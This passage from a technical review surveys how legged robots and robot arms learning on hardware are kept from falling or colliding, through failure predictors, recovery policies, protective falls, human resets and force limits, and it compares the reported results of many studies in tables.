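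In simulation, the hand-set region had 335 falls with the look-ahead and 551 without it. The difference between 551 and the critic's count is within the variation between runs. The look-ahead was off on the A1. The fixed one-second recovery may have had the same effect there, since it is much longer than the 0.16 seconds that ten steps cover, but the table of simulation results doesn't include a version with that recovery. The gap in interventions, however, was large both in simulation and on the robot.

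False alarms are a problem for hand-set regions too. When the team halved the permitted sideways speed and roll rate in the strictest version, interventions more than doubled and the final reward dropped by over half. Falls decreased from 335 to 275, which was well within the variation between runs. Doubling the look-ahead from 10 to 20 steps worked better. Falls dropped by 39 per cent, interventions rose by 67 per cent, and the reward was only slightly lower.

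The decline in intervention share on the real A1 is easier to interpret than SEVI's, because the trigger compares measurements with fixed limits instead of relying on a critic's estimates. The decline means that the measured tilt, height and speeds stayed within their limits more often. The policy could still move in risky ways within those limits, for instance through pitch rate or forward speed, which they don't cover. The robot didn't fall in the first two tasks, which suggests that this wasn't a serious problem there.

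### Fall prevention in work from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have reduced falls mainly by changing how the robot explores and how the policy updates. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) trained a 60 kg Unitree B1, nearly five times as heavy as the A1, to walk from scratch in about an hour. It used neither a failure predictor nor a recovery policy, and the robot did not fall in any of five trials.

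Their method shifts the weight of the reward between speed and balance during training:

weight on speed = 1 − Δ, with Δ = min(1, (roll / 0.2)² + (pitch / 0.2)²)

The remaining weight Δ goes to the penalties for tilting. The algorithm estimates the angles, in radians, from recent episodes and adds a safety margin of three standard deviations. If the estimated roll is half the limit and the pitch is zero, Δ is 0.25, so speed still has three quarters of the weight. At the limit, speed has no weight. This weight changes as soon as the measured tilt does, while Ha and colleagues' multiplier needs several updates to reach a high value.

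The controller also does much to prevent falls. A rhythm generator produces the leg movements, and exploration changes its settings once per episode instead of adding noise to every motor command. The robot learned short steps with little foot lift and reached 0.3 m/s after about 40 minutes. It dragged a wheeled frame with slack ropes as a precaution, and a person turned it around near the edges of the test area. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong compared reward schemes only in simulation, where a fixed penalty, once tuned, also kept violations low, at three in 25,000 steps. The new method had one in 50,000 steps and produced faster walking. It did not prevent falls by a simulated one-legged hopper, which is harder to balance. Five trials without a fall are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45 per cent per trial.

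According to *STRIDE* (2026), quadrupeds already learn to walk within minutes on hardware, but this is especially difficult for humanoids. Its method reduces falls during training by 81 per cent in simulation, compared with a version that has softer motor control and does not exploit the body's symmetry. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a robot arm holds a humanoid upright and gradually lowers its support as the humanoid learns. The failure trigger is again a pair of thresholds, one on the torso's pitch and one on the sideways or forward force at the arm. When either is exceeded, the arm lifts the humanoid back up, so a person doesn't have to reset it.

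*SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used the scheme closest to Yang and colleagues', on a real Unitree Go2 quadruped. It kept the hand-set safe region but used a learned recovery policy, trained in simulation with varied masses, friction and pushes. It also restricted what the task policy could learn by freezing the network from simulation and training only a small correction to each layer, which cut the number of trainable parameters by about 99 per cent.

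| Average failures per run | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters trained, no switch | 14.25 | 69 |
| All parameters trained, with switch | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Small correction trained, with switch | 0 | 2 |

Failures include falls, collisions and joints that exceed their limits. If the table is right, the switch prevented about half of the failures in trotting and three quarters in jumping, and limiting the updates prevented nearly all the rest. But the article's text gives 27 failures for jumping with the switch, where the table gives 17.5, and says that the full method had no failures in any run. It is also unclear whether the counts come from the real robot, because the section on hardware describes only jumping and reports rewards. In that section, an hour of training with the small correction raised the reward from −19 to −7, while the reward levelled off near −15 when all parameters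 were trained.

Switching to a recovery policy can also distort what the main policy learns. *SafeExplorer* tested Yang and colleagues' rule of storing the proposed action with a penalty in simulation. On the four-legged Ant, whose recovery policy was weak, the corrected method reached the target reward in all ten runs, while that rule and the four other baselines never reached it. The distortion should matter most when the recovery behaviour is often in control, as it was in the A1's two-leg task.

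Daneshmand and colleagues call the hand-set region a significant limitation of their system. They report that learning the region in simulation was often ineffective because the learned boundaries did not match real-world contact forces and motion, but they give no measurements of this. For the ordinary critic, which predicts reward, they report a final error of 0.2 when it stayed frozen after the move from the training simulator to different physics, and 0.007 when it could adapt. A fall predictor trained in simulation may face a similar mismatch, and its errors would affect when the robot gets help.

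## Collision and fall predictors trained in simulation and used on real legged robots

Yang and colleagues tested a critic that had learned from a simulated policy that was trying to fall. Simulated data may work better if they come from the behaviour that the predictor will judge. In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a task policy and then fitted a collision predictor to that policy's simulated runs. Their robot, a 12 kg Unitree Go1 quadruped, ran at up to 3.1 m/s on hardware.

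### A predictor fitted to one policy

The task policy, which He and colleagues call the agile policy, learned to reach a goal position as fast as possible, with a large penalty for each collision. It receives 11 distances to obstacles, measured along rays spread across a quarter circle in front of the robot. On the real Go1, a separate network estimates these distances from a depth camera.

The team then froze the agile policy, recorded 200,000 simulated episodes of it running among obstacles, and fitted a reach-avoid value network to them. The network estimates whether the robot will reach its goal without hitting anything if the agile policy stays in control. It learns from the recursion

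V(s) = max{ ζ(s), min{ l(s), V(s′) } }

- ζ(s) marks failure. It is 1 in a collision and −1 otherwise.
- l(s) marks arrival. It equals tanh(log(d / 0.5)), where d is the distance to the goal in metres, so it is negative within half a metre of the goal and close to 1 far away.
- V(s′) is the value of the state that the agile policy reaches one step later.

Suppose the robot starts 5 m from the goal, where l is 0.98. If it stops 0.25 m from the goal without a collision, l is −0.6 there, and the "min" passes that value back to the start. If it hits an obstacle on the way, the value at the collision is 1 and every earlier state gets a positive value. A run that times out short of the goal also gets a positive value, because l never drops below zero. The alarm can therefore go off when the robot is about to get stuck as well as when it is about to crash.

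This recursion follows the agile policy's own actions, whereas the latent safety filters assume the best available action at every step. Its network can therefore learn from recordings alone, but the values it learns apply only to that policy. Discounting is negligible (γ = 0.999999), as it is in those filters.

The failure signal jumps from −1 to 1 at the moment of impact, which makes the value hard to learn. The team therefore relabelled the last ten steps before each collision with numbers that rise evenly from −0.8 to 1. The complete system collided in 5.7 per cent of simulated episodes with this change and 14.7 per cent without it.

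### Searching for a safer velocity

On the robot, the agile policy stays in control while the estimated value is below −0.05. Once the value reaches that threshold, the software searches for a new velocity command, made up of a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate:

minimise the distance to the goal 0.05 seconds from now, subject to V(command, goal, rays) < −0.05

The search feeds candidate velocities to the value network in place of the robot's actual velocity and adjusts them in up to five gradient steps. A recovery policy, trained to change speed quickly, then tracks the resulting velocity command. It may drop the robot onto its knees to brake. When the value falls below the threshold again, the agile policy resumes.

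The search looks for a velocity from which the agile policy could finish the run safely. It treats the robot as already moving at that velocity, although braking takes time. As in Recovery RL, the alarm and the escape depend on the same network.

He and colleagues tested the system in simulation with eight obstacles in a 5.5 by 4 m area, running 10,000 episodes for each of three trained policies.

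| Simulated system | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Agile policy with switch | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Policy trained with a Lagrange penalty | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |

The switch removed about three quarters of the collisions, but timeouts rose by almost as much as collisions fell, and the gain in successes is within the variation between policies. The switch's advantage over the penalty is mostly speed. Collisions stayed between 4.3 and 5.8 per cent for thresholds between −0.001 and −0.1. The remaining collisions therefore probably came from values that were badly wrong or from recoveries that failed, rather than from values just on the wrong side of the threshold. He and colleagues don't count badly wrong values and failed recoveries separately.

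The real robot ran in a dim corridor, a furnished hall and an outdoor playground. The full system succeeded in nine or ten of ten runs at each site. The agile policy alone was faster than the full system but collided more often, and the penalized policy was slower and less safe. This is stronger evidence than in most of the arm studies, because the same task policy was also tested on the real robot with the switch off. The paper doesn't report how often the switch intervened or how many interventions were unnecessary.

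The one collision in the corridor happened because the ray network did not detect an object in the poor light. Given the wrong distance, even a perfect value network would have failed to raise the alarm. He et al. also expect failures in other settings. The value network trained only with stationary obstacles, so the robot may not escape something that moves faster than the recovery policy can move the robot. Dense obstacles can trap the robot, and it has no camera facing sideways or backwards.

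### When the floor or the load changes

He and colleagues showed the Go1 running on icy snow and carrying 12 kg, but gave no collision counts for these conditions. *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports some collision counts for them. The paper extends the earlier system with a network that estimates the robot's payload, its centre of mass and the floor's friction from the last 50 steps of the robot's own sensor readings. Both the agile policy and the value network receive these estimates, so the alarm can come earlier when the robot is heavily loaded and needs longer to stop.

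The team tested three systems on a real Go1. A trial succeeded if the robot ran to the goal and back without a collision.

| Condition | Original system | With physics estimates | Adaptive policy with penalty, no switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No load, ordinary floor | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 5 kg load | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Wet grass slope | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Slippery floor with a dry carpet | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
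| Total | 11 of 32 | 26 of 32 | 13 of 32 |

Zhong and colleagues report a collision rate 2.36 times lower than the original's, but 2.36 is the ratio of successes. Failures dropped from 21 to 6, a factor of 3.5.

The original predictor worked nearly as well as its successor under ordinary conditions but was almost useless when the robot carried a load or walked on a slippery floor. The agile policy was partly responsible, since it could not turn the loaded robot through 90 degrees. The hardware trials don't separate the predictor's effect from the policy's, because both received the estimates. In simulation, the new agile policy collided in 10.4 per cent of episodes without the switch and 1.1 per cent with it. About half of the avoided collisions became successful runs, and the rest became timeouts.

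The new system depends heavily on its estimates. When the team replaced them with random numbers in simulation, every run ended in a collision. Switching to the recovery policy made the estimates worse at first, because the network had been trained only on the agile policy's movements. Further training on simulated runs that alternated between the two policies cut collisions from 3.1 to 1.1 per cent.

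### An alarm that makes the robot fall

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fall predictor on a Unitree G1, a humanoid that is 1.3 m tall and weighs 35 kg. The predictor monitors the robot while an ordinary walking controller is in charge. When it classifies the robot as falling, a protective policy takes over, which is designed to make the fall as harmless as possible, not to keep the robot on its feet. A false alarm therefore makes the robot fall, whereas the Go1 only loses a little time if it brakes unnecessarily.

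The threshold for such a switch should therefore be much higher than for a switch to a harmless recovery. Let p be the probability that the robot will fall if the walking controller continues, D the damage from an unprotected fall and D_p the damage from a protected one. Switching is worthwhile only if

p · D > D_p, or p > D_p / D

In simulations by Meng and colleagues, the protective policy reduced the average peak contact force from 4,036 to 1,279 newtons. If damage were proportional to that force, the system should switch to the protective policy only when a fall is at least 32 per cent likely. If that policy did no damage, any risk would justify switching. A threshold like the da Vinci's 0.05 makes sense for a recovery with little downside, but on this humanoid it would cause many avoidable falls.

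To train the predictor, the team simulated 81,920 walks, each with one to three disturbances chosen from noisy sensors, pushes, slips, trips, control delays and altered robot dynamics. For each fall, with ground impact at time T, they labelled everything before two thirds of T as safe and a short period just before impact as falling. They left out the data in between because the exact moment when a stumble becomes a fall is unclear. The predictor is a small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier readings. Its inputs are the tilt and rotation of the pelvis and the positions and speeds of the joints.

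These labels record that the robot fell while using the walking controller. A different controller might have prevented the fall, so an "unavoidable" fall here means one that this controller did not avoid.

| Steps labelled as falling (simulation) | Stable states flagged as falls | Average warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| Last 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| Last 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s |
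| Last third of the walk, with no gap | 4.1% | 1.22 s |

The article's text credits the 0.41-second warning to the 0.1-second label, but the table gives it for 0.2 seconds.

The false-alarm rate of 0.06 per cent is lower than any in the arm studies, but it counts single time steps. The predictor runs 50 times a second, so this rate averages one false reading every 33 seconds of stable movement. If one reading is enough to trigger the switch and the errors were spread evenly, the robot would throw itself down about twice a minute. The errors probably cluster in the worst stumbles, and the simulated walks were deliberately rough, so ordinary walking should produce far fewer. A rate per hour of normal operation would be more useful for deciding whether to install the system.

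Meng and colleagues don't report a missed-alarm rate for SafeFall, but Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure it indirectly in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*. They used SafeFall's labelling method to train four predictors on simulated front flips by a G1, and the predictors caught between 79 and 86 per cent of the falls. SafeFall's own predictor may miss fewer falls, because a flip is much faster than a walk.

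### How much damage the protective fall prevents

The protective policy's reward penalizes impacts on the head and hands a thousand times as heavily as impacts on the shins and shoulders. It also penalizes overloaded joints. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the policy reduced peak contact force by 68.3 per cent and peak joint torque by 78.4 per cent. The share of falls with impacts on protected parts dropped from 99 to 0.7 per cent.

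These figures compare it with a robot whose walking controller keeps running as the robot hits the ground. A fairer comparison is with damping mode, in which the motors only resist movement, since this needs no training and also reduces the forces. Against damping mode, the reductions are 59 per cent in contact force and 57 per cent in torque.

On the real G1, the team pushed the robot from several directions, made it step off a 30 cm platform and tripped it with a rope at 3 m/s. Motion capture showed a peak impulse of 286 newton-seconds over 100 milliseconds, 22 per cent less than in damping mode. This doesn't confirm the larger reductions in force. Impulse is force multiplied by time, so spreading the same impact over a longer period can halve the peak force while the impulse stays almost the same. In simulation, impulse also fell by only 18 per cent.

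The predictor raised no false alarms when the researchers pushed the real robot gently enough for it to recover. They don't report how many pushes they tried.

### A third option between continuing and falling

Ju and colleagues add an abort policy, which gives up the flip and tries to land on both feet. One predictor estimates whether the robot can continue the flip without falling in the next second, and another estimates the same for the abort. The robot continues if the first estimate is high enough, aborts if only the second is, and otherwise falls protectively. During a flip, it can switch from continuing to aborting, or from either to a protective fall, but it cannot switch back.

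Ju and colleagues trained the predictors on simulated runs that started from the states in which each policy would take control. They found that this choice affected switching between policies more than the network's design, memory and sensors combined. At a similar or lower false-alarm rate, their predictor caught 92 per cent of falls and gave 0.42 seconds of warning, compared with 0.21 to 0.32 seconds for four SafeFall-style versions.

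| Backup behaviour (simulated front flip) | Flip completed | Robot fell | Head hit the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% |
| Protective fall only | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| Abort only | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Abort or protective fall | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% |

In the second row, the robot fell more often with the protection than without it, because false alarms turned about 4 per cent of the flips that would have succeeded into deliberate falls. But with the protection, it almost never hit its head.

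The second predictor caused far more needless falls. The robot fell in 7.4 per cent of episodes when the abort was the only backup, and in 26.1 per cent with the full system. In roughly 19 of every 100 episodes, it fell on purpose although the abort would probably have kept it upright. Falling on purpose reduced head impacts by 3.4 percentage points. The trade is worthwhile only if a damaged head is worse than five or six protected falls.

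On a physical LimX Oli humanoid, the first predictor correctly classified all 13 side flips, eight successful and five failed, with an average warning time of 0.54 seconds. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that this is too few flips to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. The results are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 31 per cent and a true miss rate of up to 45 per cent.

They also tested the full system in 18 flips, with a more sensitive threshold so that the backups would act more often. In 15 of them, the policy in control at the end achieved its aim. In the other three, a backup took over after an alarm and failed. One abort did not end in a stance, and two protective falls did not protect the robot.

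### Error rates on other humanoids

Few humanoid studies measure a predictor's errors on hardware. In *Standing Tall* (2025), Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai used a pole to push a standing Digit, a 48 kg robot 1.6 m tall. Their predictor flagged seven of the 14 pushes they list (they give the number of runs as 13) and predicted the fall 1.04 seconds ahead on average. They report the false-alarm rate as unknown because the recovery controller intervened after every alarm.

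An earlier study with the same method, *Fall Prediction for Bipedal Robots* (2023), avoided this problem by testing the predictor on recordings from the real robot. The predictor made no errors of either kind. But the researchers kept the robot from hitting the ground, so the recordings can't show how long before impact the warning would have come.

| Hardware test | Missed alarms | False alarms |
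|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1, pushed while walking | Not reported | None, number of pushes not given |
| LimX Oli, side flips | 0 of 5 | 0 of 8 |
| Digit, pushed while standing | Not reported | Unknown |
| Digit, recorded pushes | None | None |

The Digit predictor was trained on pushes to the middle of the back. In simulation, its false-positive rate rose from zero to 13 per cent when the pushes came from the side. Extra training on side pushes brought the rate back to almost zero but shortened the warning for the original pushes from 1.52 to 1.18 seconds.

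Some demonstrations of protective falling use no predictor. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the researchers switched to the falling policy at the moment they pushed the robot. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), Xu, Li and colleagues trained one policy to balance, fall and stand up again, so their G1 robot doesn't need to switch policies.

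### Predicting what the fallback can do

SafeFall's predictor is specific to one walking controller. When Meng and colleagues switched to a controller with a different gait, the protective policy still worked in simulation, but they had to retrain the predictor. A predictor can avoid part of this problem by estimating whether the fallback would succeed from the current state, whatever the robot was doing before.

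Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this for a balancing policy on the G1 in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*. To make the predictor less over-optimistic in unfamiliar situations, they trained a second policy to push the simulated robot into states the predictor had not seen, then ran the balancing policy from those states to see whether the robot recovered. At run time, high uncertainty also triggers the fallback, as in SEVI.

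In simulated walking without pushes, the predictor raised no false alarms. Under the hardest pushes, it predicted every fall, but the fallback only reduced falls from 12.2 to 8.9 per cent of trials. The remaining falls were therefore all failed rescues, which a better predictor could prevent only by warning earlier. The fallback took over in 20.2 per cent of these trials, so at least two in five interventions were unnecessary. False alarms matter less here than for SafeFall, because they only make the robot stop and balance. Feng and colleagues give no error rates for the physical G1.

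In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a similar predictor for emergency stops. They start each simulated stop from a state logged on the real robot, so the simulator only has to model the stop itself accurately.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) uses two networks to decide whether a G1 humanoid should stop upright or go limp in damping mode. One estimates the probability of a successful stop, and the other is a reach-avoid value network. The robot tries to stop upright only if both indicate that it can. In simulation, the stopping policy succeeded from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 starting states taken from human motion recordings. The combined check wrongly approved 3.89 per cent of the states from which the robot would fall, and 99.78 per cent of its approvals were correct.

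If those figures all describe the same starting states, the robot could have stopped upright from 173,259 of them, but the check approved only about 113,000. The check would then have made the robot collapse in about a third of the cases where stopping was possible.

### A task policy that keeps changing

Even a predictor built around the fallback can lose accuracy when the task policy changes, because a new policy takes the robot into new states. Long and colleagues tested this in simulation, using a measure that is 1 if the predictor ranks every safe state above every unsafe one and 0.5 if it ranks them at random. Predictors trained on states from walking scored about 0.95 on states from a policy that imitates human motion, but those trained on the imitation policy's states scored only 0.83 and 0.86 on states from walking.

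Like the latent-filter experiments, these studies did not train a task policy while a predictor could interrupt it. Their hardware results therefore measure how well a predictor transfers from simulation to a real robot, but not whether it would still work after further training of the task policy.

Ju and colleagues came closest to testing this. They ran their system in simulation on 16 versions of a flip policy, saved at intervals during its training, and the system protected the robot's head with every version. But the policy had trained without the switch, so the test could not show whether a policy trained with the switch would learn to exploit it.

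## What human resets, scripted controllers and hardware contribute

Soft controllers, padded floors and people standing by all prevent damage, so a low violation count alone does not show that a failure predictor worked. Several robots have learned on hardware with these protections and no predictor. Their results suggest what a study that used a predictor might have achieved without it.

### Quadrupeds that are allowed to fall

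In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) used the same model of quadruped as Yang and colleagues, the Unitree A1, and trained it to walk from scratch without simulated data. It learned in about 20 minutes on foam tiles in each of four runs. It also learned on a memory-foam mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail.

Smith and colleagues' system did not predict falls. An episode ended when roll or pitch exceeded 30 degrees, and a get-up policy from an earlier project then stood the robot up. They don't report how often the robot fell, but they mention that after ten minutes it was taking large steps without having learned to keep its balance.

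The progress curves count only the time the robot spent on the ground, so they leave out the moments when someone lifted it and turned it round. The omission is small here because the 20 minutes consist of about 17 minutes of data, one minute of compiling software, and roughly two minutes for resets, turning the robot and other delays.

Much of the protection came from choices made before training. The policy could move each joint only within a narrow range around a standing pose, and a simulated robot without that restriction made no progress. Using a lower crouch as the standing pose led to fewer failures on the real robot, which also had a printed protective shell. Under early policies, the robot dived onto its head because the reward used forward speed measured relative to the robot's own body, so pitching forward counted as moving fast. Measuring speed along the ground removed that incentive.

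Yang and colleagues' A1 did not fall in 74 minutes of training on two gaits, so their switch may well have prevented many falls. But the A1 can evidently learn to walk without a switch, even if it falls during training. On this robot, a switch reduces wear and repairs.

Wear matters more in longer runs. In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Ahn and colleagues, 2020), small 12-motor D'Kitty quadrupeds spent 20 hours over three days without a task reward, discovering different ways to move. Random exploration loosened screws and sometimes destroyed motors. The team stopped the motor failures by capping motor power at about half.

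Those 20 hours include maintenance. The robots collected around 300,000 steps, or a little over eight hours of movement at ten steps a second, and for part of the time two robots were collecting at once. More than half of the session was therefore spent on things other than running the policy.

Sharma and colleagues tried two ways of resetting a fallen robot. A scripted get-up motion was slow and did not work from every position. In the other method, a detector checked the robot's height and tilt, and if the robot was not upright, training paused until a person picked it up. This was faster, but the detector sometimes wrongly registered the reset as complete and started the next episode too early, so the team had to write a filter to remove the bad episodes.

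If the reset detector mistakes a fallen robot for an upright one, the error would distort a study that counts falls. The next episode starts with the robot still on its side and ends at once, and the log records a fall that the policy did not cause. A safety critic trained on the same log also gets a false example. Guarded studies that use automatic resets therefore need to report the reset detector's error rate along with the predictor's.

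The team also had to keep changing the experiment as the D'Kitties learned to travel further. They removed one robot to avoid collisions, enlarged the walled area and cut the episodes from 200 steps to 60, which eventually slowed the learning.

### Machines that survive a fall, or never quite fall

*Berkeley Humanoid* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot built to withstand falls. It weighs 16 kg without arms, stands 0.85 m tall, and has aluminium and steel parts. Most of its cables run through the hollow centres of its joints. The team recorded 38 falls: 15 on unpaved roads, 14 on grass, six on stone brick and three on a running track. The only two hardware failures were caused by loose screws and glue.

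One operator could usually get the robot walking again within three to five seconds. At five seconds each, 38 resets take about three minutes. But the walking policy had learned in simulation, and the falls happened while Liao and colleagues were testing and debugging the hardware. A policy exploring from scratch might fall more often and in more awkward ways.

Size explains part of this. The energy released in a fall is proportional to the robot's mass and to how far its centre of mass drops. If that drop is the same fraction of body height in both robots, a 35 kg Unitree G1 standing 1.3 m tall hits the ground with more than three times the energy of the Berkeley robot, so a fall predictor can prevent more damage on the G1.

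In *Robot Trains Robot*, an arm catches and resets a humanoid that weighs only 3.4 kg. Four elastic ropes connect the arm to the humanoid's shoulders. In 20 minutes of training on a treadmill, the humanoid roughly doubled its walking speed, while the arm gradually came down by 2 cm so that it carried less of the humanoid's weight.

The researchers also trained the humanoid without lowering the arm gradually. When the arm stayed high, the policy's reward rose quickly during training but collapsed in the test, where the arm was 2 cm lower, because the humanoid had learned to rely on the support. When the arm was low from the start, the humanoid fell often early in training and improved more slowly.

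A policy trained with any other protection, such as a recovery controller that keeps rescuing it, could come to depend on that protection in the same way. Testing the policy with less protection would reveal this dependence. Even the final tests in *Robot Trains Robot* kept the ropes attached, and the paper does not report how many times the arm caught or reset the humanoid.

### Scripted and learned ways of getting up

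Once a robot can stand up by itself, people spend much less time dealing with its falls. The Minitaur's stand-up script worked all 49 times on flat ground, but that robot weighs 7 kg. Xu and colleagues compared three get-up methods on a G1, with ten trials per method on each of two surfaces.

| Get-up method | Flat mat | Plastic sheets over the mat |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's scripted motion | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
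| Xu and colleagues' learned policy | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| HoST, an earlier learned policy | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The script plays back a fixed sequence of joint positions. It did as well as the new policy on the mat and had one fewer success on the slippery surface, a difference far too small to be meaningful in ten trials. Xu and colleagues argue that a script with a single predefined posture cannot cope with the many ways a robot may land. That is plausible, but it can't be checked from their table because they give success rates by surface, not by landing position.

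HoST stood up in 99.4 per cent of attempts on flat ground in simulation. A guarded study that relies on a learned get-up policy therefore needs to measure the policy's success rate on the robot. If the policy worked seven times in ten and the robot fell 49 times in a session, as the Minitaur did, someone would have to pick it up about 15 times.

### Force limits inside the arm's controller

For arms, the usual protection is a controller that limits how hard the arm can press. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, published a widely used version of it as part of a software package for training robots on hardware. Like the controller in SRL-VIC, it makes the arm behave like a damped spring:

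F = k_p · e + k_d · ė + correction terms

Here e is the distance between the arm's actual position and its target, ė is how fast that distance changes, k_p is the stiffness and k_d the damping. If a policy sets a target 3 cm inside a table, the surface stops the arm while e is still about 3 cm, and a stiff arm then presses down hard. The controller therefore never lets e exceed a fixed limit Δ, which bounds the force from the spring and the damper:

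force ≤ k_p · Δ + 2 · k_d · Δ · f

where f is the number of control steps per second. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a Δ of 1 mm, for example, the arm's steady push cannot exceed 1 newton. The second term covers the worst case for the damper, in which e swings from one limit to the other within a single control step. At 1,000 control steps per second it is the larger term for any damping above 0.5 newton-seconds per metre, so the formula limits steady pressure much more tightly than brief knocks.

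Limiting the policy's own actions to 1 mm would also work, but the arm would move very slowly. In SERL, the policy chooses a target ten times a second, and the controller moves the arm towards it in 100 small steps. The arm can therefore still travel up to 10 cm between decisions in free space, and the controller's limit takes effect only when something blocks the arm.

With this controller and 20 demonstrations per task, a Franka arm took 20 minutes to learn to insert a circuit-board component and 31 minutes to learn to route a cable, including resets and planned stops. It then succeeded in all 100 test trials of each task. For a third task, moving an object between two bins, the arm learned a second policy that put the object back, so a person didn't have to do it. Training both policies took 105 minutes.

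Luo and colleagues call the limit crucial for learning tasks with contact, but they report no forces and no count of violations during training. A soft controller that limits force also cannot prevent violations that involve no force, such as entering a keep-out region, and a predictor could help most with those. Shithil and Liu included entering a keep-out region in their definition of an unsafe event, and they recorded 56 unsafe events per session when they trained with SERL on their USB task.

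### The person who corrects and resets the arm

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, in which a human operator watches the arm during training and can take over at any moment with a hand controller. The operator therefore acts as both the failure predictor and the recovery policy. The tasks include inserting memory cards, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt. Nearly all took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the final policies succeeded in every test trial.

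The intervention rate in HIL-SERL is the share of time steps in an episode during which a person controls the robot, averaged over 20 episodes. It fell to zero during training. This is weaker evidence of improvement than the same drop would be with an automatic switch, because the operator takes over when the arm is heading for trouble, but also when it is stuck or could use an example. The training instructions also tell operators to intervene often at first and less as the policy improves, which accounts for part of the decline. The perfect test scores are better evidence that the policies no longer needed help.

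These corrections did more than protect the equipment. Luo and colleagues also trained without them, using 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30.

| Task | Success without corrections | Success with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-card insertion | 48% | 100% |
| Car-dashboard assembly | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 100% | 100% |

The system stores the operator's actions alongside the demonstrations, so the policy also learns from every rescue. The task policy may also learn from a recovery policy trained on operators' rescues, as in FARL and SEVI, if the algorithm trains on the executed actions. Good examples would then explain part of any drop in failures after training, even if the alarms were poorly timed.

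Resets took up much of the operator's time. For cable clipping, a person reset the scene before every episode. Training took 28,000 steps over 75 minutes, and each episode lasted at most 120 steps, so the person reset the scene at least 234 times, or about once every 19 seconds on average. The car dashboard task also needed human resets. Most other tasks used a scripted motion to reset, although people occasionally put parts back in their holders to vary the grip.

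Training on seven of the tasks took 11 hours in total. The published step counts for those tasks add up to 216,000, which at ten steps a second means the arms spent about six hours on the tasks themselves. The other five hours went on resets, planned stops and computation. A failure predictor would not shorten any of these unless failures were making the resets slow.

For contact tasks, HIL-SERL uses the same kind of force-limiting controller as SERL. In the two fast tasks, flipping an object and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, the policy commands forces directly. Luo and colleagues considered human corrections impractical for the Jenga task. They report that training did not damage the delicate computer parts, but give no count of collisions or excessive forces.

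### What the guarded studies report

The following table covers guarded studies with results from a physical robot. A dash marks a point on which no published statement turned up.

| Study and robot | Who reset the robot or scene | What took over after an alarm | Limits set by hand | Human time reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, da Vinci | — | Learned recovery policy | Alarm threshold, keep-out zone in one task | Only data collection: about 3 hours for one task |
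| Zhang and colleagues (SRL-VIC), Franka | — | Learned recovery policy | Stiffness range, steps of at most 3 cm, alarm threshold | — |
| Zhang and colleagues (Bresa), Franka | — | Learned recovery policy | 30 N force limit in simulated training | — |
| Li and colleagues (FARL), Franka | — | Policy learned from demonstrations | Alarm threshold | Only demonstrations: 30 to 60 minutes per task |
| Shithil and Liu (SEVI), Franka | — | Policy learned from operators' rescues | Two alarm thresholds, force limit, keep-out regions | — |
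| Nakamura and colleagues, Franka | — | Learned recovery policy; in the later study also a smallest safe correction | Alarm threshold | Only labelling: 2.5 hours |
| Seo and colleagues (UNISafe), Franka | — | Learned recovery policy, then a halt until a person steps in | Alarm threshold | — |
| Cao and Bansal, Franka | — | Learned recovery policy | Cap on the search radius | — |
| Agrawal and colleagues (AnySafe), Franka | — | Learned recovery policy | Calibration setting for distance | — |
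| Ha and colleagues, Minitaur | Stand-up script and direction scheduler; a person 20 to 30 times on soft or uneven surfaces | Nothing (penalty only) | Tilt limits | Resets counted, not timed |
| Yang and colleagues, A1 | Robot walked back by itself; help after falls — | Hand-coded controller | Whole trigger region | — |
| Daneshmand and colleagues, Go2 | — | Recovery policy trained in simulation | Whole trigger region | — |
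| He and colleagues, Go1 | — | Velocity search and learned recovery policy | Alarm threshold | — |
| Zhong and colleagues, Go1 | — | Learned recovery policy | — | — |
| Meng and colleagues (SafeFall), G1 | — | Protective-fall policy | — | — |
| Ju and colleagues, Oli | — | Abort policy or protective fall | Alarm thresholds | — |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues, Digit | — | Recovery controller | — | — |

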